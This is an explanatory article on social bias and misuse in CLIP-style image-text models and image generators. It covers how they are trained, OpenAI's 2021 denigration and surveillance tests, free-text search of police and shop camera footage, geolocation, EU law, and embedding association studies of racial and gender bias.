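# Social bias and misuse of image-text models and image generators

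## How the models work and what counts as harm

Image-text models are AI systems trained on pictures and their captions, mostly gathered from the web. Some score how well a picture matches a text. The best known of these is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Similar models are now used in image search, content moderation and recommendation, as Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos note in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026). Others, called image generators, make new pictures from written descriptions. They include OpenAI's DALL-E, Stable Diffusion (which anyone can download) and the generators in the chat assistants ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

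Worries about social bias in image recognition are older than these systems. In 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures automatically, labelled a photograph of two Black people "gorillas". In 2018 *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classify people's gender from their faces. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

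### Learning from captions

Earlier image classifiers learned from collections such as ImageNet, in which paid workers sorted the pictures into fixed categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and their accompanying text, which it collected from the internet and left unsorted. The training task was to match each picture with its caption.

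Image-text models use two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. If we picture each embedding as an arrow, cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

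Training runs through the data in batches of N pairs. For each batch, the program computes the similarity of every picture to every caption, which fills a table of N × N numbers. With three pairs, the table has nine entries, three for true pairs (a picture and its own caption) and six for false ones. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion entries. After each batch, the program adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the false ones.

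The quantity that training drives down is the contrastive loss, which Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, write out in full. If s(i, j) stands for the cosine similarity of picture i and caption j, it is

L = (1/2N) Σᵢ { −log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ] − log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(j,i)/τ) ] }

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption when choosing among the N captions for picture i. The right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the true picture when choosing among the N pictures for caption i. Each logarithm penalises a low probability, and the loss is called symmetric cross-entropy because it counts both directions equally. The temperature τ sets how sharply the model distinguishes between scores. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, and dividing them by a small τ spreads them out. OpenAI started τ at about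 0.07 and let training adjust it, but capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 because training became unstable beyond that.

The formula has no term for gender, race or age. The training signal depends only on which words and pictures occur together, as Al Sahili and colleagues point out, so common captions dominate and any social information has to come in through the text. Suppose, for example, that nine in ten web photographs captioned "nurse" show women, while most of those captioned "surgeon" show men. The model has to match a picture of a woman in blue scrubs with either "a nurse at work" or "a surgeon at work". The scrubs fit both captions, but moving female faces closer to the word "nurse" makes the match correct more often and lowers the loss. The model therefore picks up the stereotype as a by-product of learning to match well, even without gender labels in the data.

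Models make more errors on people who don't fit the pattern. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models of this type. One task was to tell blond hair from other hair in a collection of celebrity photographs where hair colour is correlated with gender. Accuracy was typically lowest for blond men, the rarest group.

### Choosing a label

A model of this kind can sort pictures into categories it was not specifically trained to recognize, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each label as a short caption, such as "a photo of a bicycle". The text encoder turns each caption into an embedding, and the model picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the picture's.

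Take a photograph that scores 0.27 against "a photo of a bicycle" and 0.25 against "a photo of a motorcycle". Multiplied by 100, the highest value OpenAI allowed for 1/τ, the scores become 27 and 25. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to each number and dividing by the total:

e²⁷ / (e²⁷ + e²⁵) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

The model therefore gives the bicycle about 88% and the motorcycle about 12%.

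The 88% depends only on the gap of 0.02 between the two scores, so it does not show that either label fits the photograph well. A photograph of a teapot that scored 0.07 and 0.05 would produce the same figure. The probabilities also depend on the label set, the list of categories on offer. Adding "a photo of a scooter", with a similarity of 0.26, lowers the bicycle's probability to about 67%, though neither the picture nor the model has changed. Radford and colleagues therefore treat "class design", the choice and wording of the labels, as a source of bias in its own right, because any developer can define a category and the model will return some result. If the list contains "criminal", the model will score every face against that word. OpenAI's first tests of CLIP in 2021 used labels of this sort.

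### Making a picture

Stable Diffusion and the later versions of DALL-E work by diffusion, which means they make pictures by removing noise step by step. During training, the program adds varying amounts of random noise to a picture, and a neural network has to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, each time removing part of the predicted noise, with the user's prompt in place of a caption. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a single prompt can produce many images.

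Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, greatly reduced the computation that diffusion requires by running it on compressed images. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, an encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight. A 512-by-512-pixel image, which takes 786,432 numbers to store, becomes a block of 16,384 numbers, and a decoder restores the full size at the end.

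The early Stable Diffusion models used CLIP's text encoder, unchanged, to process prompts, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group where the model originated. The encoder's output feeds into the denoising network through cross-attention, a mechanism that gives each region of the emerging picture more information from the words most relevant to it. Whatever CLIP's text encoder had learned about "nurse" and "surgeon" therefore entered the generator too.

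Bias probably entered at other points too. In a survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues also point to the denoising network, which learns from its own set of captioned pictures and tends to produce the most common sort of person for a given word. They also suspect the compression step, which may discard details of skin tone or facial structure that are rare in the training data. Published measurements support the claim about the denoising network, but for the compression step the survey offers a plausible mechanism and no experiment.

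Newer chat systems draw the pictures themselves. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator built into GPT-4o in March 2025 as autoregressive: it produces an image in sequence, predicting each piece from the text and the pieces already made, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. OpenAI trained it on online images and text together, according to the company's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) likewise describes a single model that takes in and produces both text and pictures. This design changes how words are turned into pictures, but a model can still learn the associations in web data. Outsiders often don't know how the newest systems work. OpenAI did not disclose the architecture of its Images 2.0 model in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it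 draws*, and outside researchers have to judge such a system by the pictures it makes.

### Wrong labels and missing people

A classifier assigns labels to pictures of people, and its bias appears as wrong or insulting labels. Al Sahili and colleagues measure this with two numbers. Skew is the relative difference between groups in how often they receive a label. If the model labels 12% of portraits of Black men "criminal" and 8% of portraits of white men, the skew is (12 − 8)/8, or 50%. The harm rate is the share of all portraits that receive the label. Either number can be misleading on its own. A model that labels 0.3% of one group and 0.1% of another "criminal" has a skew of 200%, though it rarely applies the label. The skew can also be zero when the model labels a fifth of every group "criminal".

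An image generator's bias lies in which people it depicts rather than how it labels them, and it becomes visible only over many pictures. Any one picture of a man in a white coat is a good response to the prompt "a doctor". When OpenAI gave GPT-4o prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", 79% of the people in the resulting images were male, compared with 86% for DALL-E 3.

Whether 79% is too high depends on the standard, and researchers use several. Smith and colleagues distinguish between showing every group equally often and matching real-world shares, such as those in official workforce statistics. If women make up a third of an occupation, a generator that shows them as a third of its workers meets the second standard but not the first. Some researchers instead test whether the pictures are equally good for every group. OpenAI wrote that its data did not suggest a single correct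 balance. Calling a measured gap unfair requires an argument about what the model ought to show.

### Kinds of harm

In a 2017 lecture, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, distinguished allocative from representational harm. Allocative harm occurs when someone loses a good or service. For example, a recruiter searches profile photographs for "engineer", the program ranks women low, and they miss out on interviews. Representational harm occurs when a label or picture portrays a group in a harmful way, whether or not anyone loses a job over it.

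Denigration is representational harm by insult, and the standard example is the Google Photos label of 2015. Stereotyping links a group to a role or trait that the prompt did not specify. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Federico Bianchi and others in which the prompt "a person stealing" produced images of people with dark skin. A group is under-represented when it appears less often than the chosen standard requires, as women do in OpenAI's figures if the standard is equal shares. Some failures don't fit neatly into any of these categories. The survey describes generators that responded to "boy feeding woman" with an image of a woman feeding a boy, and one that returned a content policy warning when asked for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder.

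Allocative and representational harm are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The same similarity score can be harmless in a research file or determine the order of a recruiter's search results.

Every such measurement also requires sorting people into groups. A person's own account of their gender or race may differ from the category that a stranger or a program assigns from appearance, and most of this research has only the assigned category. FairFace, a collection of 108,501 face photographs that many of the tests use, has seven categories for race and two for gender. Al Sahili and colleagues describe its race categories as self-identified, but crowd workers assigned them by looking at the photographs. Radford and colleagues used the same categories for comparison with earlier work, but called them "reductive" and noted that whole demographic groups are absent from the collection.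 Non-binary people, for instance, cannot appear in its results. For generated images, only perceived categories are possible, because the people in them do not exist and cannot report an identity. If a program does the sorting, its errors affect the result, and *Gender Shades* showed that such errors can be more common for some groups than for others.

### Bias and misuse

In all the cases so far, the users meant no harm. They asked for a picture of a doctor or a sorted photo album, and the model failed them or the people in the pictures. In misuse, the model does what the user wants, but the user wants to deceive, humiliate or track somebody. The Stable Diffusion model card covers misuse and bias separately. It lists impersonating people without their consent, disinformation and deliberately spreading stereotypes as misuse. The section on bias notes that the training captions were mainly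 English and that the model's output often defaults to white and Western cultures.

Technical progress affects bias and misuse differently. A generator that follows instructions better and makes more realistic pictures is more useful to a forger, and OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 makes this point about political and sexual deepfakes, which are convincing fake images of real people. OpenAI's safeguards block some requests before generation and check each finished picture before the user sees it. These checks can stop a fake nude, but they cannot detect that the last hundred doctors were all men, because each picture passes on its own. The same document reports no results on demographic bias. Filters can even add to bias, as happened when a person asked for a picture of someone with bipolar disorder.

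## OpenAI's first tests of CLIP in 2021

OpenAI published evidence of CLIP's faults along with the model. Radford and colleagues' paper introducing CLIP has a long chapter on bias and surveillance, and *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal et al., 2021) presented the same experiments separately later that year. Anyone could write a list of categories and use CLIP to sort photographs of people into them, so the researchers wanted to see what would happen if the list was careless or cruel.

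### Insulting labels for portraits

For the main experiment, the researchers took 10,000 portraits from FairFace, which has seven race categories and two gender categories. They wrote one label for each combination of race and gender, 14 in all, and added seven more: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP had to assign one of these 21 labels to each portrait. The researchers counted every use of an added label as denigration, because no portrait showed an ape and nobody can tell from a face whether someone is a thief.

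CLIP gave 4.9% of the portraits a non-human label. The rate was 14.4% for Black faces and below 8% for every other group. The confidence interval for Black faces was 12.6% to 16.4%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Google Photos, which was trained quite differently, had made the same kind of error six years earlier when it labelled two Black people "gorillas".

The crime-related labels fell in a different pattern:

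| Perceived race | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

With the labels used in this study, CLIP most often gave crime labels to White and Indian faces, and the rate for Black faces was about a third lower than for White ones. Summaries of the study often omit this. In 2021 VentureBeat's *Audit finds gender and age bias in OpenAI's CLIP model* gave the non-human rate for Black people and the crime rates by gender and age, but no crime rates by race. The article also warned that biased anti-theft cameras could misidentify darker-skinned people more often, so a reader might well wrongly assume that CLIP had labeled Black people as criminals more than anyone else.

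CLIP gave a crime label to 16.5% of images of men and 9.8% of images of women, a rate 68% higher for men. About 18% of images of people under 20 got a crime label, compared with about 12% for people between 20 and 60. Another 14% of the images of people under 20 got a non-human label.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal these problems. According to OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, the model's accuracy at classifying gender ranged across race categories from 96.5% for White faces to 98.4% for Middle Eastern faces. A developer who compared only those figures would have concluded that CLIP treated the groups almost alike. Agarwal and colleagues argued that researchers should stop calling a model "better" just because it is more accurate, and should also consider what happens when people use it.

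### The choice of labels

The label set had categories for men and women but none for children. Because the rates for young people were high, the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again. The share of portraits given a harmful label (crime-related or non-human) fell from 30.3% to 2.3% for babies and toddlers, from 35.0% to 4.3% for ages 3 to 9, and from 29.5% to 14.7% for ages 10 to 19. The rates for adults barely changed. For people in their twenties, for example, the rate went from 16.3% to 15.0%.

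Adding a single label can change how CLIP classifies an image, as an example with invented similarities shows. Suppose a photograph of a five-year-old girl has a similarity of 0.25 with "thief" and 0.24 with "white woman", which fits her badly because of her age. CLIP multiplies the similarities by 100, so they differ by 1, and softmax turns them into 73% for "thief" and 27% for "white woman". If the label "child" is added with a similarity of 0.27, the results become 84% for "child", 11% for "thief" and 4% for "white woman".

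Adding "child" to the list gives the girl the right label but doesn't change CLIP, which still rates "thief" 2.7 times as likely as "white woman". The new label scores higher than "thief" without weakening the association behind the insult, so if the next developer leaves "child" off the list, CLIP will label her a thief again. Radford and colleagues meant this when they called class design a source of bias. The harm rate of a model like CLIP therefore depends on both the model and the label set.

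The headline figures also depend on the label set, which had no plain "person", so CLIP could recognise a person only with a label that also specified a race and gender. If a man's portrait scored 0.24 against each of "white man", "Latino man" and "Middle Eastern man", and 0.245 against "criminal", softmax would give about 21.5% to each of the first three and 35% to "criminal". The three labels that merely describe a man would hold almost two-thirds of the probability, but CLIP would still return "criminal" because it has the highest single score.

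Something like this may explain part of the high rate for White faces. When Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify faces by race, it was right for only 58.3% of White faces, compared with 91.3% of faces in the other groups combined. People seldom write "white man" under a photograph of a white man, so the phrase may be a weak match for such faces, and another label could easily score higher. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the rate for Indian faces. A second run with "person" on the list would have tested it, but OpenAI didn't report one.

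The forced choice probably inflated the rates, but real developers also write incomplete lists of labels, and a model that returns "thief" whenever the right label is missing is a hazard in a shop. A missing category also doesn't easily explain the gap between 14.4% and 5.5% in non-human labels, since Black faces had labels of their own.

The experiment is hard to repeat exactly because OpenAI did not publish the wording of its labels. *CLIP FairFace Classification*, a set of research notes posted online, describes an attempt to repeat the gender test with simple prompts such as "a photo of a white man". Average accuracy was 95.1%, compared with the 97.0% OpenAI reported. Accuracy was lowest for Black faces, whereas OpenAI had found it lowest for White faces. These differences could have come from the wording or from the version of CLIP, which OpenAI also did not specify. Gaps of a point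 or two between groups therefore mean little. The larger gaps in the denigration test are less likely to depend on these choices, but White faces ranked above Indian faces by a margin too small to mean much.

FairFace's creators discarded pictures when crowd workers could not agree on the person's race, so people whose appearance is ambiguous are scarcer in the test than on the street. Perceived race may still be the right thing to measure for this harm, because a camera system also classifies people only by their appearance. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI published the rates separately by race, sex and age, so the tables give no rate for combined groups such as young Black men or elderly Indian women.

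No real product uses these 21 labels, and FairFace's cropped portraits don't look much like footage from a ceiling camera. The test shows that CLIP had learned links between some faces and some insults, and that an ordinary-looking label set could expose them. A shop owner can't use the test to predict how many customers a given system will wrongly flag. Other researchers have since repeated the test on models trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions.

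### Members of Congress

The FairFace tests could show only the label that CLIP ranked first. To study lower-ranked labels, the researchers used photographs of members of the US Congress, following a method that Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues had developed to study commercial image-recognition services. CLIP's gender label matched the recorded gender of every member. The researchers then gave CLIP 300 occupations to choose from and kept every label whose probability passed a threshold, first 4% and then 0.5%.

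When CLIP labeled photos of members of Congress with a probability threshold of 4%, the most common labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". When the threshold was lowered to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

A probability of 0.5% is low; an even split across the 300 occupations would give each 0.33%. A developer who shows users only the top label would never see a senator labeled "nanny". But with the multiplier at 100, the similarity score of a label at 0.5% is only 0.044 below that of a label at 40%. A blurred photograph or a label set without "lawmaker" could be enough to move the lower label to the top.

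The second label set combined all the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's image-recognition services had returned for the same pictures. With these labels, the bias was plain even at 4%. CLIP attached "brown hair" and "blonde" to women far more often than to men, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. Only four occupations were more common for women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". A label such as "brown hair" may be accurate, but CLIP was biased in which accurate labels it ranked highly for women and for men.

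This time, when the threshold was lowered to 0.5%, "executive" and "military person" appeared for women as well, and the labels most typical of men became "suit" and "tie". The lower threshold exposed gendered jobs in one label set but narrowed the gap in jobs in the other, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by choosing a high or low threshold. Agarwal and colleagues left open what "sufficiently safe" behaviour would mean for a model whose worst associations are among its low-probability labels.

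### Names and security cameras

The remaining experiments concerned surveillance. One used 515 images from 12 sequences of outdoor security footage. CLIP had to choose the best description of each scene, such as an empty parking lot or a school campus, from at least six options. It was right 91.8% of the time. The researchers then added a close but wrong description to each list, such as "parking lot with red car" when the car was white. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the added description 40.7% of the time. Its accuracy was close to chance when detecting whether a small detail was present, such as a person standing in a corner.

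CLIP was more successful with photographs of celebrities, picking the right name from a list of 100 in 59.2% of cases and from a list of 1,000 in 43.3%. Random guessing would have been right in 1% and 0.1% of cases. Dedicated face-recognition systems did much better, but CLIP had learned the names from captions without being trained to recognise faces. Radford and colleagues expected that as models became more powerful, they would need fewer pictures of a person to link a face to a name, and so could identify people who are not famous.

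The test was easier than identifying people in the street because the right name was always on the list. CLIP would still have assigned one of the 1,000 names to a photograph of someone who was not on the list.

Radford and colleagues judged that CLIP would have little appeal for common surveillance tasks because better specialised tools existed. They were more concerned about niche surveillance tasks for which nobody had built a tool. Because CLIP needs no task-specific training data and takes instructions in plain words, someone with modest skills could use it to build one.

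OpenAI declared any deployed use of CLIP, commercial or not, "currently out of scope". It advised against even image search in a constrained setting unless the developer had thoroughly tested the model on that task with a fixed list of categories. It ruled out surveillance and facial recognition however well the model performed, because the field lacked agreed tests and checks for fair use. It also restricted CLIP's use to English.

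These limits were guidance, and OpenAI had no practical way to enforce them once it released the model's weights for anyone to download. The model-sharing site Hugging Face has counted 6.4 million downloads of one version of CLIP in a single month. Automated systems made an unknown share of those downloads, but many people clearly still build on the model.

### Searching footage in plain words

The niche uses that Radford and colleagues had in mind have since become products. The most important is free-text search, in which an investigator types a description and the system finds matching people or objects in recorded footage.

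Classification compares one image with several labels, whereas search ranks many images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to that of one phrase. A search for "thief" therefore has no alternative label, such as "child", to draw away wrong matches, so the remedy that worked so well in 2021 can't be applied. A plain ranking also has no threshold, so someone always ranks first, even if the camera recorded no thief. The weak associations that the Congress test found at the 0.5% threshold can determine who that is.

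In *Needle in a case*, Faber, Żurek and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a search works for criminal investigators. The team, from AGH University in Kraków and Poland's Internal Security Agency, used a small version of OpenAI's CLIP to run 33 queries on a collection of more than 80,000 images. For each query, they checked as many top results as the collection had relevant pictures. CLIP found 160 of 164 WhatsApp screenshots, 182 of 440 pictures of a man holding a pistol, and none of the four pictures of a man in a grey hoodie and jeans.

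For "Black person with a gun", two of the top eight results were correct. For "a person carrying a suspicious bag", one of the top four was correct, though all four relevant pictures were among the first 13. Faber and colleagues consider that acceptable, since an analyst can look through a dozen pictures. But in a real case the analyst doesn't know how many such pictures there are, if any, and each wrong result may show an innocent person. The researchers mention bias as a concern but don't break down the errors by group, so readers can't tell who appeared in the six wrong results for "Black person with a gun".

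The study also helps explain why a model from 2021 remains attractive. CLIP processed the whole collection in under six minutes. A newer model took about 27.5 hours to write searchable captions for the same images, and searching those captions found far fewer of the relevant ones.

Commercial systems use the same method. Axis' *Free-text search* (2026) describes how the camera maker's software picks one cropped image of each moving object, computes its embedding, and compares it with the embedding of the user's query. The underlying open-source model has more than 2.5 billion parameters, and Axis trained it further on surveillance footage. Intel's *VLM Recall Search* documents an optional feature of shop theft-prevention software that lets staff search for "the person in a blue shirt" at a given entrance and hour. The feature's default model is a version of CLIP. According to *Using Semantic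 Search*, Frigate offered OpenAI's own CLIP for searching security camera recordings.

To prevent abuse, Axis's software rejects queries that contain slurs or words for nationalities, religious clothing, emotions such as "angry", or negative judgements such as "criminal". Administrators can also read every query in a log. The filter would have blocked most of OpenAI's seven labels, but it does not change the embeddings, so a permitted query can still match some groups more readily than others. Axis also warns that its model works from still images and so recognizes actions such as running or stealing poorly.

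Axis also states that its embeddings contain nothing that anyone could map to a specific person or use for identification. OpenAI's celebrity test gives reason to doubt this, because embeddings of faces matched names in that test. The risk of identification may be slight in practice, since small, cropped figures from a ceiling camera are far harder to recognise than publicity photographs, and most shoppers have few captioned pictures online. But using embeddings does not in itself remove the risk, which depends on image quality and on how widely a person's name and face appear together.

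### Police searches in the United States

The largest documented use involves Flock, an American company with about 120,000 licence-plate readers and cameras across the country. Its FreeForm tool lets police search in their own words. Thomas (2026), writing for the company in *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*, says that plate readers allow searches only for vehicles, while video cameras also allow searches for people, such as "man wearing a cowboy hat". He does not identify the model behind the tool, so it is unclear whether it is related to CLIP.

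According to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, police departments have used the tool to look for people at least hundreds of times, sometimes across many hundreds of cameras at once. Their queries included "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person on skateboard". Some mentioned a person's race or signs of their political affiliation.

Flock's rules appear to forbid part of this. Thomas writes that slurs and personal names return no results, and that a query touching on freedom of speech, religion or assembly triggers a warning and goes to a superior for review if the officer proceeds. But he also writes that a search for "Star of David" should return nothing, so it is unclear whether such queries are blocked or only recorded. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that the magazine WIRED has since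 reconstructed part of the police interface from its code and found that it blocks some terms related to race, ethnicity and religion.

Both sets of findings can be true. Officers may have typed the queries before Flock introduced a block, or the filter may have missed them. The logs show that some officers tried to search by race, but they do not prove that the system returned any pictures.

WIRED also found a watch list, which monitors part of a city continuously until a person who fits a description appears. An officer judges the ranked results of a search, but a watch list raises an alert automatically when a match is close enough, so the choice of threshold matters again. According to TechRadar, officers can rate results to refine the page, but they have no real way to judge how inaccurate the results are.

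Police have also searched for vaguely suspicious behaviour. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports 1,200 logs in which police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. Loitering, like being a "suspicious person", is a judgement about someone's purpose, which a picture of them standing still can't establish.

### Locating photographs

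Image-text models can also help to identify people indirectly, by working out where they were from a photograph with no caption. Radford and colleagues included geolocation among CLIP's first benchmarks. In 2023 Lukas Haas and colleagues at Stanford built PIGEON on top of CLIP's image encoder. Given four Street View images of a place, it guessed the location to within 25 kilometres more than 40% of the time, and it ranked among the top 0.01% of players of the online game GeoGuessr. By April 2025 general-purpose models could also do this, and TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT users were uploading restaurant photographs and menus and asking OpenAI's o3 model to name the place.

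### Legal limits

The European Union's AI Act, as Axis summarises it, prohibits systems that sort people by their biometric data to work out their race, their politics, their religion or philosophy, their sexuality or sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union. The prohibition took effect in February 2025. A shop in the EU that used CLIP to sort customers by the race labels in OpenAI's test would very probably violate it.

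Much of what OpenAI tested falls outside the ban, however. The listed traits do not include sex, age or suspected criminality, although another clause of the same article restricts predicting a person's crimes from profiling alone. The ban also exempts some categorisation of biometric data by law enforcement, which has the strongest interest in such searches. A search for "person in a blue shirt" does not involve inferring any of the listed traits, regardless of which faces the model ranks first.

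## Learned associations in CLIP and their effects in use

OpenAI's 2021 tests recorded which label CLIP ranked highest, so adding or removing a single label could change the result. From 2022, several research groups examined the underlying similarity scores. If CLIP's embedding of "nurse" is closer to pictures of women than to pictures of men, it stays closer whatever other labels a developer uses.

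### Measuring an association

The method comes from psychology. The Implicit Association Test compares how quickly people pair a social group with pleasant and with unpleasant words. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between embeddings of words, and other researchers later extended the idea to pictures. The result is an embedding association test. For one word and two groups of pictures, it gives an effect size:

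d = (mean similarity to images of women − mean similarity to images of men) / standard deviation of the similarity to all the images

In an invented example, CLIP scores the similarity of the word "nurse" to eight portraits, four of women and four of men. Three of the women and one of the men score 0.26, while one woman and three men score 0.22. The women average 0.25 and the men 0.23, a difference of 0.02. Every score is 0.02 from the overall mean of 0.24, so the standard deviation is also 0.02. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a d of 1. It would be 0 if the two averages were equal and negative if the men's were higher.

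Dividing by the standard deviation matters because CLIP's scores for faces lie close together. *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) compared thousands of faces with single labels and reported standard deviations from 0.006 to 0.028. A gap of 0.02 can reorder a whole page of search results, even though it is small on a scale that goes up to 1.

Researchers also run the test in reverse, comparing one picture's similarity to 25 pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", with its similarity to 25 unpleasant words, such as "grief" and "disaster".

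### Who is simply "a person"

*Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) applies the linguistic idea of markedness to CLIP. The word "lion" can refer to either sex, while "lioness" is marked as female. To test which people are marked in a similar way in CLIP, the study used the model to compare 86,744 FairFace photographs with seven labels of the form "a photo of a Black person" and the plain label "a photo of a person".

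CLIP ranked the plain label first for 47.9% of White faces, less than 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and at most 5.0% of faces in each of the Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian groups. When the alternatives were gender labels, it ranked the plain label first for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. When they were age labels, it did so for at least 39% of people in each age band between 20 and 59, 6.7% of people over 70, and fewer than 1% of children under 10.

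A likely explanation is that people writing captions tend to mention what they find unusual and leave out what they take for granted. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) also links the male default to training images that show more men than women.

The result for White faces fits the idea that the lack of a plain "person" label raised their rate of crime labels in OpenAI's test. Wolfe and Caliskan didn't test this idea, since they included no crime labels. The idea doesn't explain the high rate of crime labels for Indian faces, because CLIP chose "person" for fewer than 1.5% of them.

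"Default" has a narrow meaning here. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) measured how similar computer-generated faces were to neutral phrases such as "a photo of a person", without comparing them against other labels. Asian women scored highest and Black men lowest. Both findings can be true because CLIP can give an Asian woman a high score for "person" and a still higher one for "Asian person". The 47.9% therefore depends partly on how little the word "White" adds to the match.

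*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that CLIP associated American identity with whiteness. This association can affect image generators steered by CLIP, which could lighten the skin in a starting picture of a Black person when the prompt mentioned national identity.

### Faces between two groups

In the United States, the "one-drop rule" classed people with any Black ancestry as Black. Psychologists use the broader term hypodescent for assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan tested CLIP for hypodescent using portraits of volunteers who had stated their own race. They used an image generator to blend an Asian, Black or Latino face into a White face of the same sex in steps of 5%, and made 1,000 series for each pairing. The table gives the share of half-and-half faces that CLIP matched more closely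 with the minority label than with "White".

| Group blended with White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 89.1% | 47.2% |
| Latina or Latino | 75.8% | 45.2% |
| Black | 69.7% | 53.8% |

The pattern was strong for women, slight for Black-White men, and absent for the other two groups of men. Studies of human observers had found a stronger pattern for men than for women. For Asian-White women, CLIP favoured "Asian" until the Asian share of the blend fell to about 20%.

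Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP has absorbed an American racial hierarchy, but their measurements also allow a simpler explanation. As a face changed from Black to White, its similarity to "White" hardly changed and closely followed its similarity to "person". Only the similarity to the minority label changed much, so it largely determined which label scored higher. This could happen simply because captions rarely mention that someone is white. When the researchers added "mixed race" to the labels, it scored highest on average for the intermediate Black-White faces, so CLIP had kept the information that these faces were mixed. The midpoint face is also halfway between two sets of numbers inside the generator, so it may not look halfway to a person.

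A second finding is harder to attribute to a missing word. In the Black-White series, the more closely a face matched "Black", the more it was associated with the unpleasant words. The correlation was 0.48 for men's faces and 0.41 for women's. It was negative in the Asian-White series and close to zero in the Latino-White series.

### A wider vocabulary

These early studies used few labels and a single version of CLIP. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words in ten categories, including occupation, crime, health and religion. They turned each word into a caption, such as "a photo of an ambitious person", and used each of four models to retrieve the 100 FairFace portraits most similar to it. The models included OpenAI's CLIP and a public counterpart, OpenCLIP, trained on LAION data.

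OpenCLIP associated "terrorist" more strongly with Middle Eastern faces than with all other faces (effect size 1.05). It associated "ambitious" more with men (0.53) and "bossy" more with women (0.60). More than half the faces retrieved for "homemaker" were of Indian women, a pattern that testing gender or race alone would have missed. Across the categories, OpenCLIP had the least racial bias of the four models but the most gender bias, so ranking the models by a single measure of bias would be misleading. A version of CLIP that other researchers had debiased for gender had the most racial bias.

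The researchers also published the top word in each category for each group, but a word can rank first even when no association exists. The top political word for Black faces was "populist", with an effect size of −0.07, meaning it lay slightly further from Black faces than from the rest. The researchers chose the words by hand, partly from suggestions by GPT-3.5, and acknowledge that the choice leans towards Western concerns.

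If women smile more often than men in a collection of ordinary photographs, an apparent link between women and "friendly" may really be a link between smiles and "friendly". To separate such effects, Hausladen and colleagues used 18,000 synthetic faces that differed in one controlled respect at a time. Changing a smile affected CLIP's scores for social traits more than changing age did, and lighting mattered about as much as age. Uncontrolled photographs can therefore distort the measured size of a bias. But race and gender still had effects of their own, and CLIP's scores for Black women were often extreme.

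Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They ran 26 association tests on each model, and 79% of the 3,406 results leaned the same way as human associations. Some tests concerned flowers and insects or instruments and weapons, so that percentage does not measure social prejudice alone. The choice of training data best predicted a model's bias, and the model's architecture made little difference.

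### Search results and recognition errors

Users can see an association when it changes which pictures a search returns. One measure of this effect, MaxSkew@k, is based on the group most over-represented in the first k results. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between that group's share of those results and its share of the whole collection, so perfectly proportional results score 0. If 14 groups are equally common in the collection and one supplies 50 of the first 100 pictures for "homemaker", its share of the results is seven times its share of the collection, and the skew is ln 7, or about 1.95.

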